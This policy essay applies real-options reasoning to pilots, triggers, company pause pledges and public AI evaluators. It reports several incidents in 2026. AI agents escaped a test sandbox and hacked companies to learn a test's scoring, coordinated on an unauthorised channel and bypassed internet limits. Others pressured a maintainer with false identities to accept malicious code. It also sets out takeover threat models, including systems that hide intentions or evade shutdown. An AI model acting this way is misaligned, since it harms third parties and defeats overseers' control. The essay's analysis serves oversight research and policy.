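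Differences in the teachers' measured characteristics explain little of the gap. Evidence from Bold and colleagues instead suggests that opposition from officials and politicians delayed the reform, and that the two organisations interpreted the same contract terms differently. Geography probably doesn't explain the gap either, because the charity's programme raised scores in varied settings, according to *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier working paper by the same team.

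A government that relied on the earlier trials would have been right about contract teachers but wrong about its own programme. In the shop example, this is like learning that demand is high and then putting a different manager in charge of the second shop. If she has only an even chance of matching the first shop's results, the second shop is worth 7.5 again, and the company should not open it.

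The working paper links the gap partly to political forces that emerged as the programme grew. Hiring a few extra teachers in one district threatens hardly anyone, but changing how the state hires teachers nationwide can provoke organised opposition. If that happened in Kenya, even a small pilot run by the ministry might have missed the problem.

This is one programme in one country, and the ministry might have improved with practice, as California's new teachers did. But there is some evidence against this. Certain features of the contracts brought larger gains under both the charity and the ministry, yet the government did not adopt them outside the trial schools.

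### Conditions for a pilot that can expand

A pilot gives a government a real option on a larger programme only if it tests what the expansion would need and then keeps it in place. Five features seem most important. The school studies support the first two most directly, and the other three rest more on reasoning and on the cases of idle factories and teams.

**Ordinary staff.** The pilot should use the kind of staff and managers that the expansion would use. In Kenya that meant the ministry. Organisers often prefer exceptional staff to give the idea its best chance. This is reasonable for a first test, because if the method fails even then, there is little reason to continue. If it succeeds, a second pilot with ordinary staff should come before any large commitment. Pilots that place a few outstanding evaluators inside AI companies don't show whether ordinary evaluators could do the same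 work, and trials of verification methods at a fully cooperative laboratory don't show whether the methods would work at a less cooperative one.

**Ordinary suppliers.** The pilot should also get its inputs from the same sources the expansion would use. Even then, it will usually be too small to cause a shortage, so planners have to calculate the demand separately. For example, reducing classes from 30 pupils to 20 requires 50% more classes. Before 1996, planners could have compared that increase with the supply of qualified teachers without running a trial. A pilot in every school in one district would reveal some of the strain on supply, though the district could still attract teachers from neighbouring districts.

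A written expansion plan should state who will hire and train the new staff, what equipment they need and which permissions will take longest. The pilot team should write it before they leave, since they know which parts of the official procedure they had to change. The plan can be tested by asking people from outside the team to open a new site using only the plan and noting where they get stuck. As Fogbank's lost impurity showed, no document will include what its writers never noticed, so the government should also keep a few of the original staff.

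A successful pilot on a one-off grant may have to wait a year or more for new money, and its staff may leave in the meantime. The government can shorten this delay by approving in advance a larger sum that officials may spend once the pilot has met its target. The pilot also needs a small yearly budget to keep its core team together. The American vaccine centres had plenty of money for set-up but too little to keep their staff in practice.

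Before the pilot begins, the government should set a stopping rule that specifies which results would end it and who will decide. In the shop example, a company that opened the second shop regardless of demand would lose 0.5 this year and the equivalent of about 0.45 next year. With the freedom to stop, it expects to gain 0.41. Stopping is hardest when a programme is popular. Parents and politicians can easily monitor class size, as Chingos notes, but estimating how much the smaller classes helped took years of data.

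The stopping rule should cover the expansion as well as the pilot. A government can expand in stages, choose at random which places go first, as in Kenya, and compare them with places still waiting. California could have done this in 1996 by having some schools wait a year or two. During an epidemic, that delay would usually be unacceptable, so the trials with ordinary staff and suppliers have to take place between epidemics.

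## Deciding when to expand

Even a well-tested pilot with its staff still in place won't expand until somebody orders it. The holding rule accounts for this with w, the chance of timely use. The earlier examples treated w as a single guess, but it depends on several steps, any of which can stall.

### From signal to order

Somebody must detect the danger, and the people in charge must agree that the signal warrants a response. An official needs legal authority to act, a treasury has to release the money, and a buyer has to place orders that suppliers can fill. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening in time, provided that the earlier ones did, then w is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. That is just above the 0.29 needed to justify setting up the capacity in the $10 billion example. If the chance at each step is 75%, w falls to 0.24, and the payer should not set up the capacity.

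Detection can stall when the people who see the damage do not know its cause. Intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did not find until 20 July that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives OpenAI's account.

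Agreement can stall because officials ask for more proof than the decision needs. In the vaccine example, the government pays 60 to expand and prevents harm of 200 if the disease spreads. Once delay becomes harmful, it should expand when the chance of an epidemic passes 30%. An official who insists on being 90% sure would reject some expansions with an expected benefit almost three times their cost. That caution is understandable, because the public will blame the official for a false alarm, while the harm from a late start is harder to attribute to anyone.

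The people who see the danger may also lack the power to act on it, or the law may impose a delay, like the 200 days' notice that a treaty requires before some nuclear tests. Those who do have the power may hold back if acting would leave them with a large bill, as when BARDA avoided declaring its vaccine sites ready because of the fees. Finally, the orders may have to wait for something else, as the EU's reserved factories would have to wait for the Commission to choose a vaccine.

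### Do organisations really treat these projects as options?

Managers also have to be willing to stop. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that many staged investments are not real options. Paying in instalments limits a company's losses only if it stops paying when the results are bad, which they think organisations are poor at doing.

The holder of a share option can see the share price every day, cannot change it, and loses the option on a fixed date. A company developing a new technology has no such price and usually no such date, and its own work changes the project's prospects. A missed target shows only that the engineers could not reach it with that much time and money. Managers can never prove that a project could not succeed, because somebody can always propose another year, method or group of customers.

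Executives and project managers also see a project differently. Adner and Levinthal distinguish between "holding the option" and "being the option". An executive with many projects loses little by dropping one, but the manager who runs it may lose a career by dropping it, and knows less about the alternatives. Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that kept surviving after the firm had formally decided to end them.

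Their remedy is to fix the project's scope, deadlines and criteria for success before it starts. The drawback is that a team that must stop on schedule may abandon an unexpected discovery. They conclude that real options suit investments with clear limits, such as a foreign factory or a licence, better than open-ended research. They also propose testing whether companies really use options logic by checking whether they abandon projects earlier and more often than other companies, as they should if they do.

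McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A company can also change a project's size, delay it or turn it to another use. They compare a project to a ship searching an uncharted river for gold. The owners can give the captain general limits, but they cannot say in advance at which bend he should turn back. He learns what to look for during the voyage, and criteria fixed at the start would reflect only what people knew then.

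They also argue that organisations have other ways to end projects, such as changing the managers, publishing a spending limit, or having different people start and evaluate a project. One of them advised a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth. The team instead targeted small markets where customers would pay for what already worked. Because the company had spent less, it was easier to close the venture later and fold the work into an existing business, as it did.

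This is a good defence of staged projects but a weaker defence of calling them real options. McGrath and colleagues would deny option value only to an investment that creates neither future choices nor preferential access to opportunities, and almost every investment creates one or the other. A manager could use that test to justify continued funding for a disappointing project. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal replied that their critics had mistaken a strategic tradeoff for a problem of implementation. A company that stops projects efficiently will miss some discoveries, however well it manages them.

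Another reply, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that the danger of continuing to fund failing projects lies mainly outside unregulated, profit-seeking companies. This is a concern for standby capacity because governments, charities and regulated firms pay for most of it. The same article argues that when returns are volatile, the option's holder must be free to choose when to exercise it.

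Li, James, Madhavan and colleagues (2007), in *Real Options: Taking Stock and Looking Ahead*, explain that waiting before closing a losing project can be rational when restarting is expensive and prospects may improve. They also describe an experiment in which people running a simulated marketing project took longer to quit when the feedback was more variable. An outsider cannot easily tell sensible patience from wishful thinking. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* adds that managers may exercise options wrongly or drop valuable ones because real assets have no readily visible price.

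The evidence on whether real options logic works is mixed. *Real Options Logic Revisited* (Klingebiel and Adner, 2015) measured how companies allocated money to new products. Companies that invested in stages sold more new products. Starting small helped only when companies also moved money between projects, and companies that did neither of these also did well. After allowing for these effects, there was no significant difference between real options logic and other methods. So staging seems useful, but calling it an option adds little unless the organisation changes its behaviour.

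Standby capacity has the same problem in reverse. Its owner has to accept that a danger is serious before the worst harm occurs, and can always ask for more evidence. The team that is "being the option" may also favour expansion because its members' jobs depend on it. I therefore expect the case for advance criteria to be stronger here than in product development, where a company that stops too early loses a discovery. A government that expands too early usually loses only money.

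### Three kinds of trigger

Someone or something must apply a criterion that was set in advance. An automatic trigger releases the capacity when a measurement crosses a threshold, a delegated trigger leaves the decision to a named official, and a negotiated trigger requires several parties to agree.

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility insured the world's poorest countries with money from investors in pandemic bonds and similar contracts. It paid out automatically when an outbreak met set criteria for size, spread and growth. COVID-19 met the growth criterion only as of 31 March 2020, according to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m* (2020). On 17 April the independent firm that tracked the virus reported that the outbreak had met every criterion, and on 27 April the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average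 of about $3 million each, according to the World Bank (2020).

The payout was early relative to the number of cases reported in the poorest countries. They had reported only 4,653 when the trigger was met, or 0.62% of the world total, though they were probably testing few people. But the outbreak was nearly four months old by then, and the strict threshold that protected investors from false alarms had delayed the payment.

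The US Congress had no trigger, yet it acted a month before the insurance money reached the allocation stage. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and Congress passed the CARES Act, a large relief law, on 27 March, according to the US Treasury's *Notes to the Financial Statements*. By 12 June, officials had processed more than $512 billion in guaranteed loans to small businesses and other organisations, but the speed caused confusion and raised concerns about the loan programme's integrity (GAO, 2020).

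The comparison favors Congress, which was helping its own voters in a rich country when the disaster was already visible. The poorest countries could not borrow on that scale. Voting after a disaster begins can raise a lot of money quickly, but by then a factory has lost years in which it could have trained its staff.

Oil reserves provide examples of the other two designs. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 and impeded oil shipments. On 11 March the 32 members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest release in its history (Hernandez and Lawler 2026, *IEA members agree to record strategic oil reserve release to tame prices*). According to the IEA (2026), this was the sixth joint release since its creation in 1974, and members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks,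 plus 600 million that companies held under government obligation.

Within that agreement, each government used its own powers. *IEA nations to release 400mbbl of oil amid Middle East crisis* (Mishra, 2026) reports that President Trump authorised the Department of Energy to release 172 million barrels from the American reserve. Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026) reports that Japan had said it would release oil whatever the others decided. Delegating the decision to one government or person can therefore avoid waiting for the negotiation, but that government or person may hesitate or act for political reasons.

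| Design | Example | From event to decision | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Pandemic insurance, 2020 | 37 days from the pandemic declaration | The measurement lags behind the danger |
| Delegated | American oil reserve, 2026 | About 12 days from the start of the war | The official hesitates or misuses the power |
| Negotiated | IEA oil release, 2026 | 11 days from the start of the war | One party can delay or block the others |
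| Vote after the event | CARES Act, 2020 | 16 days from the pandemic declaration | Nothing is ready, and haste causes errors |

Even after the decision, the oil took time to arrive. According to a later IEA update, members in Asia and Oceania could supply their stocks immediately, but stocks from the Americas and Europe would not be available until the end of March.

The IEA's speed shows that negotiation can be quick, but its members had unusual advantages. The oil was already in storage, they had released oil together five times before, and they all wanted lower prices. A negotiated pause in AI development would be much harder to agree on after an emergency has begun, because a company that stops alone may lose its business to a rival, while a country that releases oil alone loses little.

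A payer can also combine these designs. Crossing a set threshold could automatically release a small first sum, enough to recruit staff and reserve supplies, while an official is authorized to act sooner and a larger group decides on the full expansion. A false alarm would then waste little money, and the first steps would not have to wait for the larger group to finish negotiating.

### Whether an AI warning would come in time

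For AI, planners have no agreed measure like infection counts, so many people expect a frightening incident to trigger expansion. Those who want an immediate halt to frontier development doubt this will work.

They argue first that there may be no warning. An AI system that wanted to take control and understood its situation would have reason to behave well until it could succeed, so its first visible attempt might succeed.

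The opposing view is that companies replace their models often and that the models' abilities are uneven. A system that expects its developer to retrain it soon might try to seize control before it is ready. It might also be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging its chances of success. The Hugging Face attack does not settle this, because OpenAI's agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, not to seize control. It does show that AI agents can cause a serious, public incident that falls far short of catastrophe.

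A warning may also be ambiguous. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that an AI system had helped somebody design a virus would be harder still. The developer may have deleted its records of the conversations, and a careful attacker could split the work between several accounts or run a model on their own computer. Some dangers also grow so gradually that no single event stands out, as with armed drones in war. And people who agree that AI caused the harm may still want more AI, for instance to defend their networks against the next attack.

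Finally, a convincing warning might come too late. A severe pandemic could occupy governments for years while AI development continued. If doubters would be persuaded only by an AI system seizing a data centre, by then nobody might be able to respond. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, the sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise it only to about 1% if evaluators found a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

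The reasons to hope that an incident would prompt action are mainly political. Governments rarely pass costly laws against a danger that has never appeared, but after an incident they are asked to respond to a failure rather than act on a forecast. People may also change their minds more than they predict. However, governments tend to favour whatever proposal is ready then, and COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, since the American vaccine consortium lacked dedicated money.

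Some writers on AI safety argue that if incidents prompt governments to act, making today's systems behave better could remove the warnings without removing the later danger. This is a reason to fund plans and verification methods that do not depend on incidents. It is still better to fix known faults, because nobody can ensure that the next incident will be small or that governments will respond to it well.

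### What followed the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July 2026. By the end of the month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials and that the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

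On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, two days after OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the attack. On 9 September it called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). After another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again (Press Trust of India, September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

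The government's response was weaker. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in the second week of September (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, Axios, September 2026). On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force (*'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, NDTV Profit, September 2026).

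The attack was only one cause of these steps. Axios also traces the pressure to earlier events, including Anthropic's disclosure in April that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit hidden security flaws. But the attack clearly prompted OpenAI's first pause, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

Detection took about a week, and many people inside the companies soon agreed that the signal counted. The response then stalled because nobody already had the legal authority to make every company slow down together, and ten weeks of public concern did not change that. The pauses depended on the company that had caused the incident, and the September failure came less than a month after that company resumed its largest run.

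### Promises to pause

Companies can also set triggers for themselves. In a conditional commitment, an AI company promises that if its models reach a set level of ability, it will put specific safeguards in place before going further. As written, this is close to an automatic trigger, but the company usually sets the threshold, measures its own models against it and decides whether it has kept the promise.

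Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026). The policy now relies on published safety plans and risk reports (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, April 2026).

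The reason is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the danger may arrive almost as soon, and the most cautious company will have less influence over it. Admitting this openly also has some merit, because a pledge that a company would break under pressure misleads governments that rely on it.

Transformer (February 2026) summed up the critics' view in its title, *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies have the strongest incentive to cut corners. A company's lead is hard to measure, and the company has an interest in judging it to be small. Anthropic also changed its promise before it had been forced to stop, which is the kind of renegotiation that Adner and Levinthal warn about.

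McGrath and colleagues would probably answer that a company should revise its criteria as it learns. That is fair when it has learned something about the danger or the safeguards, but less persuasive when the main change is in how much the promise would cost. An outside body could help by measuring the threshold and approving any change to it. The company could also agree that changes take effect only after a delay, so that it cannot rewrite the rule when it is about to apply.

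None of this would keep rivals from overtaking a company that pauses. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and the July petition made a similar request because its signatories believed that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. If all the leading companies had to stop at the same threshold, each could keep its promise without falling behind. Until such an agreement exists, Anthropic's commitment to pause binds the company only when it is well ahead.

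## Evaluators, reserve experts and legal powers for AI oversight

Three months before the Hugging Face attack, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) proposed in *Radical Optionality* that democratic governments prepare for AI emergencies without regulating heavily in the meantime. Governments would build up the staff, information and legal authority they would need to regulate well later. This is close to warm standby for a regulator, though Winter and Bullock set almost no limit on what governments should pay for it.

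### The argument for preparing now

The proposal rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers may well build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows with any confidence what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. Such a powerful technology, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
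4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology arrives.

The fourth assumption matters most for standby capacity. If a government could recruit a good team of evaluators in a month, it would gain little by employing one early. The first assumption may be stronger than the argument needs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident needed expert investigators even though the agents had not transformed the economy.

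Winter and Bullock would begin by requiring companies to share information. A reporting duty requires a company to send details of its models to an agency in confidence, and a transparency duty requires it to publish them. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have covered companies' internal safety tests and their protections against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Producing the test results takes much more work, but frontier companies mostly run such tests anyway. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would later add audits, in which an outsider checks whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

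They would also protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or deal with them. An engineer who discovers a problem while doing other work may not be protected.

Another problem is deciding which models a law should cover. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments. But legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update the definition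 of covered models.

The rest of their list includes government testing of models, support for independent testers, and security standards that companies would have to meet to win federal contracts. Some rules could take effect only after a specified event. Governments would also hire more experts than they currently need and could keep a reserve corps for emergencies.

### Spending almost without limit

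Winter and Bullock want "an almost unlimited amount" of public money and political effort to go into these preparations because the stakes are so large. They write that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting its money, a 5% chance of improving the outcome of history's most important invention would justify the cost "a thousand times over".

A measure that costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of helping breaks even if the help is worth $2 billion. It returns a thousand times its cost only if the help is worth $2 trillion. A good evaluation team might be worth $2 billion in a dangerous year, but to be worth $2 trillion it would have to change the course of the whole transition. The holding rule depends on G, the gain from readiness, not on the importance of the event.

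High stakes don't make standby capacity more likely to be ready or to be used in time. If nobody can act on the evaluators' findings, another $100 million for evaluators achieves little. Specialists are also scarce, as qualified teachers were in California, so a government that hires very quickly may mostly take people from other safety work. The argument from high stakes supports spending much more than most governments do now, but it doesn't help them decide when to stop.

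### Whether ready powers invite misuse

Libertarians worry most that an agency with new staff and powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly provide information and expertise, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. This is a good answer for reporting duties, testing and whistleblower protection, but the measures listed in their reply don't include flexible rules and definitions. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" can bring more companies under the law without a vote. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this tradeoff elsewhere and would limit how much authority legislatures delegate.

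Flexibility can also weaken democratic control. An agency that skips public consultation can respond faster, but citizens lose the chance to comment. Winter and Bullock answer that an unprepared government might do worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the US government will take over the development of advanced AI in a crash project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. A government with better information and more options would be less likely to feel forced into such a project, but Winter and Bullock accept that the same preparation would make the project easier to run.

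The danger they take most seriously is that a government could use its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents, so they do not recommend broader emergency powers. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They concede that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. One safeguard they suggest is to let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

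Leaving out emergency powers is defensible, but it leaves a gap at the point where the response to the Hugging Face attack stalled. A government could have excellent evaluators and full reports and still be unable to stop a dangerous project, so w would remain low. Dormant rules could fill part of this gap. In a quiet period, a legislature could debate a temporary power to halt training, tie it to a specified danger, limit it to a few weeks and let a court review each use. This power would be harder to pass into law than a reporting duty, but easier to supervise than powers that officials improvise in a crisis.

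### Leaving it to the market, or restricting AI now

Some people think governments should do much less. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and helps industry agree on voluntary standards. Supporters of this view cite nuclear power, arguing that excessive regulation kept cheap, clean energy off the market and led to many deaths from air pollution.

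A second group would rely on private regulators. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed that the government license competing private bodies and let AI companies choose among them. These bodies could adapt faster than a government agency and draw on the industry's own experts. Winter and Bullock reply that a competent public office would still have to license the private regulators, and that only a government can compel a company that refuses to cooperate. This is a strong objection to a purely private system, but a licensing office might need far fewer experts than one that tests models itself.

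Winter and Bullock also warn supporters of the market that an unprepared government may panic and regulate badly. Bullock (2026) adds that companies might prefer competent, targeted rules if public demand for regulation surges. The events of 2026 provide little support for this so far, as the US government responded to months of public alarm with a voluntary accord. A frightened government might still overreact later, but lack of preparation can also lead it to do very little.

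Others want strict rules now. The strongest form of the precautionary principle would prohibit a risky activity until its developers can show that it is safe. Some supporters reason that even a very small chance of extinction outweighs a large but finite benefit. *Keep The Future Human* argues that restraint need not mean giving up much, because AI tools "can greatly speed advancement in other positive technologies, without AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

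Winter and Bullock answer that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The first point depends on whether countries can verify each other's restraint. The second is fair, but their case for almost unlimited spending also multiplies a small probability by an enormous stake. They give much more weight to lost innovation than to public spending. Someone who gave lost innovation less weight could use the same reasoning to defend restrictions today.

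Waiting can also remove options, because even a well-staffed agency cannot recall every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once a company has published them. Winter and Bullock add that people who want a ban should support their measures in the meantime, since a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Their argument is persuasive unless the smaller measures use up the political will for larger ones.

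### Public evaluators in late 2026

The United Kingdom has come closest to building what Winter and Bullock describe. It founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute received £240 million in 2025 and has a yearly budget of about £66 million, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. It lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

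These figures suggest that building a team of this size can take up to three years, even with strong political support. The yearly cost is up to £660,000 for each technical employee, which has to cover other staff and computing as well as salaries. Computing can be a large expense. The institute has warned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A government that plans to expand its testing quickly therefore needs assured access to computing power as well as a list of experts.

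In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, this would raise the yearly budget by about 60%. The Budget also provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit is the closest thing to a dedicated emergency team, but it has to recruit staff before it can respond to incidents.

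The American counterpart is much weaker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the UK institute's budget (Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Other staff have also left, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

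| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Funding plans | £120 million more, announced October 2026 | House committee advanced a bill to authorise funding, June 2026 |
| Leadership | Interim director | Acting director since July 2026 |
| Publication | Reported on its own agents' misconduct in August 2026 | Has stopped publishing its research |

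The centre has also moved closer to the White House. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

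Both views are plausible. Evaluators who report to the White House may get a faster decision, which raises w, but if politics affects what they report, q falls. Winter and Bullock thought it quite unlikely that skill at safety testing would contribute to government abuse. The American case suggests a different problem, in which a government keeps its evaluators but the public stops hearing from them. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices much of the technology industry, serve at the president's pleasure. A reader of Bullock argued that this makes it very hard to build an expert staff.

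Raising the American budget to the British level would cost about $70 million more a year, and the holding rule can show when that would be worthwhile. Suppose that the evaluators are needed in an AI emergency in 4% of years, that officials act on their findings in time in half of those cases, and that the money raises the centre's chance of performing well from 20% to 60%. The increase is then worthwhile if good evaluators improve the outcome of an emergency by at least $8.75 billion. If officials act in time in only one case in ten, the required improvement rises to almost $44 billion. These probabilities are guesses, but they illustrate why the centre's authority and independence matter as much as its budget.

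Congress could make the centre more stable by giving it a basis in law. The House science committee advanced a bill to do this in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Winter and Bullock call this the first step for the United States.

The EU AI Office already has a legal basis. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, companies document their safety measures and the risks of their models, and send some of this material to the office. But the office struggles to recruit, which Winter and Bullock blame on slow procedures and political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. Most frontier companies are also American, which limits what the EU can find out. The EU currently has the clearest legal powers, while the UK has the strongest public team.

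### Hiring experts and keeping others in reserve

Public evaluators compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Meta has offered some AI specialists packages worth ten figures, according to Bullock. A package of $1 billion would fund the American centre for 100 years. Very few people receive such offers, and safety evaluators can do useful work without being among them. An agency cannot match what companies pay the experts they want most, but it can offer public service, unusual access and faster hiring. The UK has made recruitment from frontier companies one of its institute's performance targets.

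Winter and Bullock suggest that the United States could create a reserve corps of private-sector experts to advise the government in an emergency, or change the law on temporary staff exchanges to bring in people from companies. Members would keep in practice through their ordinary jobs, as reservist nurses do, so the cost could be small. Sixty members each spending ten days a year on exercises at $3,000 a day would cost $1.8 million a year, before administration and security checks.

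The main difficulty is that a reserve's best-qualified members may work for the company under investigation, or for one of its rivals. In a crisis that affects the whole industry, their employers will also want them at work. NIST describes the same problem for shared backup sites, which several customers may need at once. A government that needs 20 people should probably enlist two or three times as many, including some from universities and other industries. It should also settle contracts, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules in advance, since these could take longer than the emergency allows.

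### Outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack was a rough test of how quickly outside experts can start work. The investigators were METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They and OpenAI published reports on 26 August 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, so the outside investigations took at most 37 days.

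METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked. At one minute per item, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read everything. Six people working on nothing else could finish in five weeks, or fewer people could if they used software to sort the material.

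METR and Redwood could start quickly because they already studied this kind of system. Their regular work kept them in practice, just as making seasonal vaccines does for an influenza vaccine factory, so no government had to pay to keep them on standby. Their speed mattered because OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run soon afterwards.

Some emergencies would be harder to investigate. This investigation concerned one known incident, and the investigators presumably depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence. A company with more to hide could refuse to cooperate or release only selected records. Several companies might also need investigators at the same time, and few organisations have the right experience. A government could reduce both problems by agreeing fees and priority access with several groups in advance and requiring companies to preserve their records after an incident.

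The UK institute investigated its own agents that summer. During a cybersecurity exercise in July, agents took unauthorised actions against real online projects and people in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge, who refused to accept it. The institute found no resulting harm and reported the incident on 4 August.

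The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so these runs are not a guide to how often ordinary products misbehave. They do show that evaluators can find and publish embarrassing results within weeks, and that testing dangerous abilities creates its own risks. An agency that expands its testing in a hurry therefore needs to expand its supervision too.

### Laws passed ahead of use

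A legal power costs little to keep on the books and, unlike expertise, is not lost when a team disbands. It can still go out of date, as the SB 1047 threshold would have, and it is useful only if officials know when it applies.

A British bill illustrates the second problem. The House of Lords added AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, probably because of the Hugging Face attack. The new clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, and that the bill would let companies choose whether to report near misses. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's firm monitors AI agents and would benefit from stricter rules, but the unclear trigger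 is still a weakness. On 30 November the government still planned to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

The United States has relied on voluntary guidance for such incidents. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published practices for handling cases in which highly capable agents, without instruction, take significant actions that breach task or oversight limits. Eurasia Review's article argues for a standard record of near misses too, so that companies and countries can compare them. Such reports would help with detection, the first step in w, and give agencies regular work before an emergency.

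American states have moved ahead of Congress. California and New York require frontier companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a register of auditors. A delayed start gives auditors time to train and companies time to prepare. But until audits become mandatory, auditors may have few paying customers, and a register can fill up with firms that have never examined a frontier model. The American vaccine centres had the same problem. States could avoid it by paying for a few trial audits before 2028.

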